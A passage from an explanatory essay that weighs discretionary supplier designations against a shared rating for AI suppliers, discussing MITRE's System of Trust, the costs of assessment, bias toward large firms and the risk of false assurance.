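Discretionary judgements can be useful when an agency has secret evidence of sabotage or faces a threat so rare that no statistics exist. Private buyers use discretion too. MITRE notes that foreign ownership can rule out a supplier for some government bodies but be a minor concern for a company. However, outsiders can't check these judgements. A supplier that disputes a measured error rate can ask someone to repeat the test, but it has to go to court to dispute a designation, and Anthropic's cases have lasted for months without a final answer.

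### Should there be one rating for everyone?

Supporters of a common rating want to replace thousands of private judgements with one that everyone can use. A shared scale would let a company compare its risks with those of its peers, as Dark Reading's *MITRE Rolls Out Supply Chain Security Prototype* points out. Sharing assessments would also cost less. If 200 small insurers each spend £5,000 on assessing each of the same ten suppliers, they spend £10 million in total. A thorough shared assessment at £50,000 per supplier would cost £500,000, and each supplier would answer one set of questions instead of 200.

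Small buyers would gain most from supplier ratings, because many can't afford a proper assessment. They may now choose the most famous supplier, so even ratings of mediocre quality could improve their decisions.

A common rating could also protect large suppliers from competition. Some questions in MITRE's catalogue favour established companies, such as those about a supplier's age, credit rating and market strength. A two-year-old firm that tunes models would be flagged for its age before anyone had tested its work, even if its model was excellent. The cost of being rated also favours large firms. A £50,000 audit takes 5% of the yearly revenue of a firm that earns £1 million, but 0.005% for one that earns £1 billion. The European Union tries to reduce this burden by letting smaller providers file simplified documentation.

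A supplier's age and finances are still relevant. If the software firm goes bankrupt, nobody may be left to repair the assistant. But age and finances should not affect a rating for accuracy. If one rating led most buyers to choose the same two or three suppliers, a single fault could affect all those buyers.

Official grades could also give buyers false assurance. The product manager who assumed that checking was someone else's problem would have an even better excuse not to check if every supplier had a grade. MITRE's *Terms of Use* state that its method "will not guarantee full trust coverage", but a buyer who reads only the grade in a sales brochure won't see that disclaimer. Suppliers would also have more reason to game a rating that every customer used.

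Martin hoped the System of Trust would become for supply-chain security what generally accepted accounting principles are for business. The comparison is a helpful argument for standard reporting, but not for a common rating. Accounting principles make companies' reported income and debts comparable. They don't measure how good an investment a company is, and two investors can read the same accounts and reach different decisions.

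Suppliers could likewise answer one set of questions in one format and attach their evidence. That would provide most of the comparability and nearly all of the savings, while each buyer would still decide how much each answer counts and which answers rule a supplier out. A small insurer could reuse the evidence about the software firm's finances and security, and spend its limited budget on testing the assistant with its own policies.
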